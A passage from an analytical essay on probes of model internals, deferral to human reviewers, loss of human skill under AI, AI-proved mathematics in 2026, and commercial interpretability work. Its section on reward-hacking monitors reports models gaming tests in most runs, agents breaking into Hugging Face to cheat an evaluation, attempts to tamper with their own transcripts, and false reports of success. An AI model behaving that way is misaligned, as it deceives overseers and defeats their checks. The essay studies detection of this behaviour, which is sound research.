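| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The error rate among accepted outputs is 0.43% instead of 2%. Reviewers see about three false alarms for every real error, because good outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. At the prices above, accepting everything would cost $100,000 (200 errors at $500 each), and so would reviewing everything. Using the probe costs $6,500 for reviews and $20,000 for the errors it misses, or $26,500 in total. If reviewers miss half of the errors in the outputs they review, another 80 get through and the total rises to $66,500.

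The same probe is less useful on a model that makes fewer errors. If only 0.2% of the outputs were wrong, it would flag 16 wrong outputs and 499 correct ones, so about 3% of its flags would be right.

### A chess network that discards the right move

A probe on a model's activations can improve on the output only if the activations contain information that the output lacks. The chess engine Leela is a clear example. Its 15-layer network normally chooses a move only after the last layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* obtained a choice from every layer by switching off what the later layers add and passing the result straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, an earlier layer chose that move and a later layer replaced it with another.

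The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test whether the network had looked ahead, they cut a single connection that carries information about the player's next move back to the current one. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this changed the odds of the right move more than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head. The network therefore uses its look-ahead in these positions, but something outweighs it.

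The researchers suspected that the network favored safe play, so they steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On another 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same steering but got 129 wrong that it had solved without it. These results are good evidence about the cause of the failure. The steering would work better as a repair if someone could apply it only where needed, which again requires a signal that the output is wrong.

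Leela's network has such a signal in its value head, a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move better than the one after the network's own choice. One possible rule is to defer whenever the two outputs disagree. The rule's usefulness would also depend on how often they disagree when the chosen move is good, which the 97.0% figure doesn't measure because it covers only failures. The comparison also started from the known solution, whereas in a real game the value head would have to rate the position after every legal move.

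That is close to what Leela's ordinary search does. When the researchers ran the search used in training, its top move was correct in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Running the network again without search would not help because it returns the same probabilities each time. Someone using Leela to play chess should therefore let it search, and has little need for the internal signal. Examining the network's internals was useful for explaining why it fails without search.

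### Monitors for reward hacking

An output can pass every test and still be dishonest. In reward hacking, a model satisfies the measure of success without doing what people wanted, for instance by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50–96% of runs by three of the most capable open models on three common tests for AI agents. Its definition is broad and includes copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

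To build a monitor, Goodfire computed a difference in means from simple synthetic examples of code, the same calculation that Carter and Nielsen used to find a direction for bold type. Goodfire then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most strongly activate the resulting direction. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another was about a network for converting aerial photographs into street maps, which hid information in its images for later use. Neither passage looks like the training examples, so the direction probably tracks the general idea of gaming a measure.

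According to Goodfire, the resulting probes generalise well beyond their training data. They also catch hacks that a second language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning. Using a second model this way is slow and expensive at this scale, and the written record is not always complete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation, and some of the models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The other inexpensive signals are even weaker. An agent that has cheated may confidently report success, and if 96% of runs involve cheating, repeated runs will mostly agree.

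A monitor can seem better than it is when hacking is common. If at least half of all runs contain a hack, a monitor that flags every run will be right at least half the time. Its false alarms on honest runs therefore matter too, particularly if the agents will work on tasks where hacking is rarer. The two internet passages only describe gaming a measure, so an agent that notices a loophole and decides not to use it might activate the same direction and cause a false alarm.

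Goodfire proposes two uses for the flags. Developers could pause a run while a hack is in progress, which is a form of deferral. They could also look for tasks with many flags, because some tasks are broken or impossible and can only be passed by cheating. The second use tolerates more false alarms, since developers would act on a cluster of flags rather than a single one.

### Probes for fabricated facts

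Language models invent names, dates and references that look real. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of probes for this problem in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of prompts about science, famous people, publications and court cases. Claude, with web search, then marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. They trained a probe to predict these labels from the activations at each token (a word or part of one). Like the Alzheimer's test, the probe converts a weighted sum into a probability.

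The score for a whole name or date is the highest score among its tokens. For example, if only the last two digits in "born in 2002" are wrong, a high score there is enough to flag the whole date.

A second version, the adapted probe, also makes small changes to the model so that errors become easier to detect. Obeso and colleagues compared both with cheaper signals. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is a form of confidence. Semantic entropy compares repeated answers, by sampling several, grouping those that mean the same thing and measuring how spread out the groups are. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

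| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had no training on the medical or mathematical questions. On long answers, they also outperformed a model asked to judge whether one of its own sentences contained a fabrication. The probes' advantage is clearest on long text. On trivia, with the smaller 8-billion-parameter Llama, token entropy scored slightly higher than the simple probe (0.94 versus 0.92).

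A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold where the adapted probe wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, it caught 72% of fabricated ones. In an answer with 50 names and dates, five of them invented, it would catch three or four of the invented ones and also flag four or five real ones. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged items as fabricated.

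Obeso and colleagues also tried a crude form of deferral, in which the model stops and says it doesn't know as soon as any token's score crosses the threshold. Without this monitor, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The monitor raised the share of attempted answers that were right, but reducing fabrications meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this loss too large for practical use. Having a person review flagged answers would save many of the correct ones but take the reviewer's time.

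### Whether cheaper signals would do

Other researchers disagree about how much activations add. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven small models on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability that the model assigned to its own words detected errors better than a probe of its activations did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 using this probability and 0.671 using the probe. Steering along the probe's direction corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. The probe's one advantage was that it can be used before the model writes its first word, when there are no output probabilities yet.

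*MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Measures of output confidence had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.50, no better than guessing, while established methods that read activations reached 0.80 to 0.94.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. In one common design, researchers give the model a true and a false answer to the same question, and a detector has to tell them apart. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that agreement between repeated answers was almost useless in such a test, with an AUROC of at most 0.541. The paper acknowledges that the design favours probes. Repeated answers measure how unsure the model is about the question, which doesn't depend on the answer the researchers supply. *PARALLAX* (2026) identifies a related fault in which activations recorded just before the answer can already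 contain its text, so a detector may learn from the answer's wording.

The amount of training data may also matter. Roy and colleagues had only 500 questions per model, while Obeso and colleagues trained on thousands of long answers. On the evidence so far, output confidence is a reasonable first choice for short answers from small models. The case for probes is stronger on long text, where one paragraph can mix true and invented details.

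A second model that reads the text can detect errors very well if it also has the source documents. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested ways to display warnings. For that experiment, they had GPT-5 compare each sentence of AI-written answers with the documents that the questions were about. It flagged all 104 sentences that contained planted errors and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. This was an easy test, since GPT-5 had also written the text. Still, a company whose model answers questions from company files may not need a probe.

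Probes also may not need the deployed model's internals. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model usually detected fabrications in another model's text almost as well, losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) relies on this, using the activations of a separate "observer" model that reads the finished answer. The signal therefore seems to come largely from the text and general knowledge, and less from anything specific to the model that wrote it. A company could get it from an open model even if the developer of its main model shares no activations. This is a mixed result for the complement position, because reading internals adds something, but they need not be the internals of the model in use.

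### Changed inputs

A probe may be less accurate when people use the model for something the probe's training examples didn't cover. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short trivia answers and tested them on long ones, the AUROC was about 0.10 lower than for probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short answers. Developers who want one probe for both lengths should include long answers in its training, though these cost much more to label.

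The threshold can fail even when the scores still rank outputs equally well. If a new kind of question raises every output's score by the same amount, the order of the outputs and the AUROC stay the same, but more outputs cross the fixed threshold. If this raised the false alarm rate in the invented example from 5% to 20%, reviewers would receive 1,960 good outputs instead of 490. In *Grounding Probes*, the default threshold was further off on unfamiliar data. Each of the paper's probes is specific to one model, layer and level of numerical precision, so a company that replaces the observer model, or compresses it to save money, has to refit the probe.

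Probe readings can also change as a conversation continues. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to models' first answers, then applied the same probe after the user spoke again. With Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe may track how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is true. If so, it could give false reassurance when a user has talked the model into an error.

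To notice failures like these, a company also has to review some accepted outputs. In the invented example, a random 1,000 of the 9,350 accepted outputs should contain about four errors. If reviewers find twenty, the probe has probably stopped working.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A flag prevents harm only if the person who receives it recognises the error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. In the invented example, 75% of the 650 flagged outputs were also good. Without explanations, participants rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice and 30.1% of the right advice.

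Reviewers who did the same with the 650 flagged outputs would correct 64 of the 160 errors and spoil about 147 of the 490 good outputs. That would leave about 283 errors: the 96 they failed to correct, the 147 they introduced, and the 40 the probe missed. The model made only 200 errors by itself, so people would be better off accepting all its outputs.

The rule for deferring therefore needs another term. Let s be the share of good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, and suppose that each such mistake also costs L. Deferring is worthwhile only when

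L[rp − s(1 − p)] > c

Even if reviews cost nothing, p has to be above s/(r + s), which is 43% with r = 0.400 and s = 0.301. Members of the public judging car prices are a poor substitute for specialists with time and reference works, but the calculation shows why a company should measure r and s for its own reviewers, which it could do by mixing known errors and known good outputs into their work.

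Professional knowledge does not guarantee a high r. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw suggestions from an AI system during practice consultations. When the displayed suggestion was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In 19 of 47 consultations (40%), physicians who could not see the suggestions still made the error the system would have suggested. The difference could be due to chance. The 40% rate suggests that many of the system's errors came in cases that were also hard for the physicians, where a human reviewer offers limited protection. Reviewers may also get worse at the task if they seldom do it unaided.

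People do better when a flag directs them to something they can check. Kamei and colleagues gave 12 people AI-written answers about fictional companies, along with the source documents, and tested what they learned in 960 trials. Participants answered 78.1% of the questions correctly with no highlighting, 84.4% when the software highlighted doubtful sentences, and 87.5% when different colours separated contradictions from unsupported claims. In a smaller follow-up, accuracy was lower when the researchers deliberately reversed the labels, so incorrect flags can do harm.

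The probes for fabricated facts flag the particular name or date that someone should look up, which helps a reviewer much more than a single score for the whole answer.

### Whether explanations help

The experiments give little support for telling reviewers why the system flagged an output or why the model gave its answer. In Kamei and colleagues' study, accuracy was 87.5% with coloured highlights alone and 86.9% after adding a written reason for each flag. Participants generally ranked the displays with more information higher, so their preferences were a poor guide to what helped them.

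In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, adding explanations to the advice raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Their rejection of incorrect advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. They made more correct decisions overall because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right, but they got no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

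The researchers also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the assessments. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed. A display that shows several internal signals from one model could mislead reviewers in the same way, because they may treat the signals as independent evidence.

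Two reviews of the wider literature appear to conflict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The benefit over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

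Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured the effect of explanations more directly by comparing people who received AI predictions with explanations to people who received only the predictions. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the most carefully conducted studies, the improvement was 0.05, and the true effect could be zero. Haag's figure is the better guide here because Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways.

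More persuasive explanations do not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or exam results using AI predictions, some with neutrally or persuasively worded explanations. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change meaningfully. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation.

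The most promising exception is an explanation that argues against the answer as well as for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people exam problems in science and mathematics that were too hard for most of them to check. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy figures they report:

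| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the two-sided version clearly moved both rates in the right direction. But each group had 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

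Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, which improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. The effect of explanations also depends on the reader. Cau and Spano (2025) looked at cases where an AI system was wrong and had low confidence, the cases a deferral rule is most likely to send to a person. Explanations made people who don't particularly enjoy hard thinking less likely to accept the wrong answer, but made people who do enjoy it more likely to accept it.

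## Maintaining human understanding while AI does the work

Passing a doubtful output to a person helps only if that person can do better than the model. People usually gain that ability by doing the task themselves, so this safeguard may weaken as the model takes over the work. They can lose the skill to do the task, the ability to judge someone else's answer, and their understanding of why the right answers are right.

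Colonoscopy illustrates the difference between skill, judgement and theory. A doctor uses skill to spot a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, in a video. If software draws a box on the image, the doctor needs judgement to tell whether the box contains a polyp or a fold of tissue. Theory explains why some polyps turn into cancer and why removing them prevents it.

A doctor's skill fades without practice, and occasionally working without the software should restore it. Judgement may last longer because the doctor still sees every case, but it depends on finding out which of the software's answers were wrong. Users of a system that is nearly always right get little of this feedback unless someone mixes known errors into their work. Many people know a theory and books record it, so it survives when one doctor stops practising. It dies out when too few newcomers learn it, and it never forms if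 nobody works out why the results hold. Teaching and clear writing can renew a theory, and findings from a model's internals might too.

### Doctors after the software is gone

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

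The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods, so the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain part of the drop. For example, if staff kept the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń and colleagues were also cautious, concluding that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

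A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With software | Afterwards |
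|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors had kept almost none of their gain (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). They seemed to have kept part of it before the adjustment, but their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms.

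For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss of five percentage points. The Polish study's ratio was 0.69, just below the interval.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when the software was on, a habit that could carry over to the next patient. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

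Training with the software might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with it did better on their own afterwards than doctors trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for the result. All of these studies measured skill, and none tested whether doctors became worse at rejecting a box the software had misplaced.

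### Students and Go players

Students who start with AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Everyone then took an exam without help.

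Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI (about 50 marks instead of 60, for example). The tutoring version used the same model but removed most or all of the harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

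*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, suggests the same. One of the researchers told FutureEd that students might be surrendering their thinking to AI in writing and science as well as mathematics. FutureEd cautions that the paper does not settle how much harm AI is doing.

Professional Go players, by contrast, improved after AI overtook them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to compare the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. If these were 48% and 50%, for instance, the player's move was two percentage points worse.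 The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

Go players played better after AlphaGo and made more novel moves, meaning moves nobody had made before in the same situation. *AI makes humans better*, a post on a Go forum about press coverage of the study, reports that 62% of games contained innovative strategies in 2016 and 88% in 2018. Some of these strategies came from programs, but players also invented strong moves of their own.

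Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and they conclude only that AI may have improved human decisions. Their measure also favours players who copy programs, because it used a program to rate the moves. A player who had memorised a program's opening would score well without knowing why the moves were good.

Go professionals study with the program to prepare for matches they must play without it. The students with the ordinary chatbot, by contrast, could finish their exercises without learning to solve them, but those with the tutor still had to do much of the work. These studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that people keep or gain a skill when they regularly have to produce answers themselves.

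### Illusions of understanding

Exams and matches show people what they cannot do, but scientists seldom face such a clear test of whether they understand their subject. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI might therefore lead scientists to produce more while understanding less.

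Messeri and Crockett's argument starts from research showing that people mistake knowledge they have access to for knowledge they possess. A scientist with an accurate predictor may come to feel that they understand what it predicts, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory depth. Scientists may also believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, which is an illusion of exploratory breadth. They have an illusion of objectivity when they treat a tool as neutral, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and selected its data. As more scientists adopt the same tools, there are fewer colleagues who work differently and might notice what is missing.

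One reply is that scientists have always relied on knowledge they don't have themselves. Biologists use microscopes without knowing much optics, and mathematicians cite theorems they have never proved. A respondent to the survey of young mathematicians in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) accepted this, but argued that before AI, somebody had usually worked through the proof, and others could learn from that person. If a model supplies the result, there may be no such person to learn from.

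The Go study is evidence against the worry that AI narrows the range of ideas people consider, since professionals tried more new moves after AI arrived. But a Go program considers any legal move, and players soon find out whether an unusual one was good. By contrast, another survey respondent who used AI for research had missed obvious observations because the AI had not suggested them, and found it hard to look for a sixth idea after receiving five.

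Messeri and Crockett describe a risk but do not measure how often it occurs. To measure it, researchers would have to compare how well scientists think they understand something with how well they can explain it or predict new cases. Kamei and colleagues' participants generally preferred extra information even where it did not help them, which hints that perceived and actual understanding can differ.

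### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems took over much of theorem proving during a few months of 2026. Mathematics is a useful test of these worries because a proof is supposed to show why something is true as well as that it is true.

One of the most encouraging cases concerns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the first algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network without using randomness. According to their account, which computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and the three researchers verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

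The best earlier algorithm took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) is below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm will therefore save little or no computing time in practice. Its value lies mainly in what people learn from it, so simplifying and clarifying it is a substantial contribution.

Other proofs are much harder to read. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra what one component was meant to achieve, it answered by combining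 claims from all over the paper.

The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to Move 37, AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but no paper explaining them. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof would fill 60,000 pages, though Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take more than three years.

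Lean now also does part of the judging. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof the day after its release, so mathematicians can rely on the result without following the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. They also have to decide which results matter and how to present them. Terence Tao expects this to become harder as proofs arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

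Lean does not provide a theory. One survey respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. They could walk across and trust every plank, but had never climbed through the valley and did not know why the bridge had to stand there. For some results, the theory was most of what mathematicians wanted. For example, another of OpenAI's proofs showed that computers with very little memory gain nothing essential from randomness. As Aaronson notes, nobody seriously doubted this, yet a community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

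Mathematicians have quickly begun to recover the theory behind some of these proofs. By December 2, twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, one person had simplified the Lean proof and another had written an exposition. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on both to give a short derivation, but doesn't derive one of the bounds it needs. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture about the proof in Cambridge on December 1. Aaronson could outline AI proofs of a major conjecture about algebraic computation a day after their release. These proofs shorten a computation in a new way and then use diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

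This recovery was for some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which attract experts. Recovery may take much longer for less famous results. One survey respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because it depended on an AI-generated paper whose main theorem they could not understand, and none of the paper's human authors could clarify it much.

A theory also needs people to carry it on, and many young mathematicians are thinking of leaving. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and 69.9% of those who answered the question said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey spread informally through departments, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost all answers came before OpenAI's release in October.

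Some respondents also described losing skill. One had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments in papers and found that each time they did, the next argument was harder to work through alone. Others had gained from AI, including one who could understand papers much faster because they no longer had to wait for their adviser to answer a question. Both accounts are plausible, and both could be true of the same person, who would read more papers but be less able to work through them alone.

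Several proposals aim to keep people practising. One respondent's first paper grew out of simple but tedious calculations that an older student needed. AI could do them now, but the respondent wants mathematicians to keep giving such projects to students, who learn from the work and gain a mentor. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, since a paper is no longer decisive evidence of its author's ability. Oral examinations also guard against the illusion of explanatory depth, because a few questions can show both the candidate and the examiner what the candidate does not understand.

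### What reading the internals would add

None of these accounts describes people regaining understanding by studying a model's activations. Mathematicians studied the proofs, rewrote them and asked models for help. Dunn (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 for an interactive explanation of the Riemann hypothesis and published it in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. Go players learned from programs' moves and estimates. So did the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts, although researchers had used activations to choose their puzzles.

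This suggests that interpretability adds most where a model's output doesn't include the reasons behind it. A proof, even a badly written one, includes its reasons. But if a genomic model gives a variant a 97% chance of causing disease, a doctor can't learn anything about the gene by studying that number.

Go is a counterexample, because a Go program doesn't explain its moves either. But a player can try a different move, see how the program replies, and find out within minutes what was wrong with the alternative. Missing reasons are therefore less of an obstacle when people can work them out by testing the system further.

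Biologists can query a genomic model in the same way. To find a rule like the one about two DNA sequences ten letters apart, a researcher could vary the distance between the sequences one letter at a time and see that the predicted activity peaks at ten letters. This requires no access to activations, but the researcher has to know which sequences to move. Each letter has three alternatives, so a stretch of 1,000 letters allows 3,000 single-letter changes, about 4.5 million combinations of two changes, and about 4.5 billion combinations of three. Testing all the single changes is easy, but testing all the combinations of three is usually not feasible. The model's internals might show which parts of the sequence it combines, and so which combinations are worth testing.

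Biologists also get weaker feedback than Go players. Go players can tell from the result of a game whether a plan worked, but biologists who query a genomic model learn only what it predicts, not what cells do.

Language models are a counterexample of the opposite kind, because their outputs can include reasons that do not explain their behaviour. Anthropic had to revise its diagnosis of the cybersecurity incidents after relying too heavily on what Claude had written. This is a problem when people want to predict what an agent will do next, but not when they want to check a proof, because a proof's validity does not depend on how the model found it. The rule about missing reasons therefore works better for domain knowledge than for model knowledge.

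Even a well-written proof leaves out why the model chose one approach and abandoned others, which its internals might contain. The respondent who had never climbed through the valley was missing this explanation. It would be simpler to look in a record of the model's failed attempts, although newer models write down less of their reasoning.

Reading a model's internals can also leave people no more capable than before, as when a biologist receives a probe's score instead of a rule. AI systems now do much of the interpreting, as in EVEE and Biohub's protein atlas. Biologists who accept an AI system's explanations without testing them may think they understand both the model and the gene, and they get no practice interpreting either.

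Researchers could check for this the way Bastani and colleagues tested students. They would give one group of biologists a model's predictions with explanations drawn from its internals, and another group the predictions alone. Then they would ask both groups about new variants, without predictions or explanations to help them.

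## Who pays for insight from model internals

Experiments like that cost money, and so does interpreting the models. The work takes interpretability researchers, computing power and, when a finding concerns biology, a laboratory. Some organisations do it themselves. Biohub produced its own atlas of ESMC's features, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability teams. Goodfire sells interpretability work as a service.

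### What the two sides exchange

In a typical partnership the customer brings a trained model, data, knowledge of the subject and sometimes a laboratory. Goodfire brings methods, software and staff. What the customer gets back can take several forms:

- a hypothesis to test, such as a link between fragment length and Alzheimer's
- a better model, because the developer can see which faults to fix
- a monitor that runs while the model works
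- evidence about what a model relies on, which a regulator or a doctor might ask for

A hypothesis can be worth paying for before anyone knows whether it is true. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible biomarkers, of which 10 are real, and each laboratory test costs $50,000. If the company picked biomarkers at random, 200 tests would find two real ones on average and cost $10 million. If studying the model's internals produced a shortlist on which 10% were real, 20 tests would find two on average and cost $1 million.

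The shortlist saves $9 million only if the alternative is choosing at random. If the company's own statisticians could produce a list in which 5% were real, 40 tests would be enough, and the saving would fall to $1 million. A customer therefore needs to know how much better the shortlist is than one from ordinary analysis. The Pleiades study did not measure this.

### Arc, Mayo and Prima Mente

Arc Institute, which built Evo 2, was one of Goodfire's earliest collaborators. The two organisations wanted to find out what the model had learned about biology. Goodfire provided the sparse autoencoders and helped identify their features, which Arc published in the *Nature* paper and an online viewer. Arc also released the model and its training data, so it kept no exclusive claim to the model's internals. Arc uses Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria, and many outside groups use it too.

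Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, as saying that Goodfire's tools had allowed Arc to "extract novel biological concepts". The published work does not support the word "novel", because the features that Brixi and colleagues named correspond to concepts biologists already had.

Mayo Clinic contributed medical expertise rather than a model of its own. When Goodfire announced the collaboration, it said the partners would reverse-engineer genomic models to look for undiscovered biology, such as new disease biomarkers. They also hoped to check the models' predictions, reduce bias and improve accuracy.

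Goodfire released the main public result, EVEE, for free, along with a preprint and a dataset. EVEE serves the second set of aims better than the first, because its probes detect only known biology. Anyone who looks up a variant in EVEE also relies on Evo 2, although Goodfire warns that "computational predictions are not diagnoses".

Mayo, the hospital group whose name gives the work credibility with doctors, also has a financial interest in the technology, which Goodfire disclosed in the announcement. Mayo will put any revenue towards patient care, education and research.

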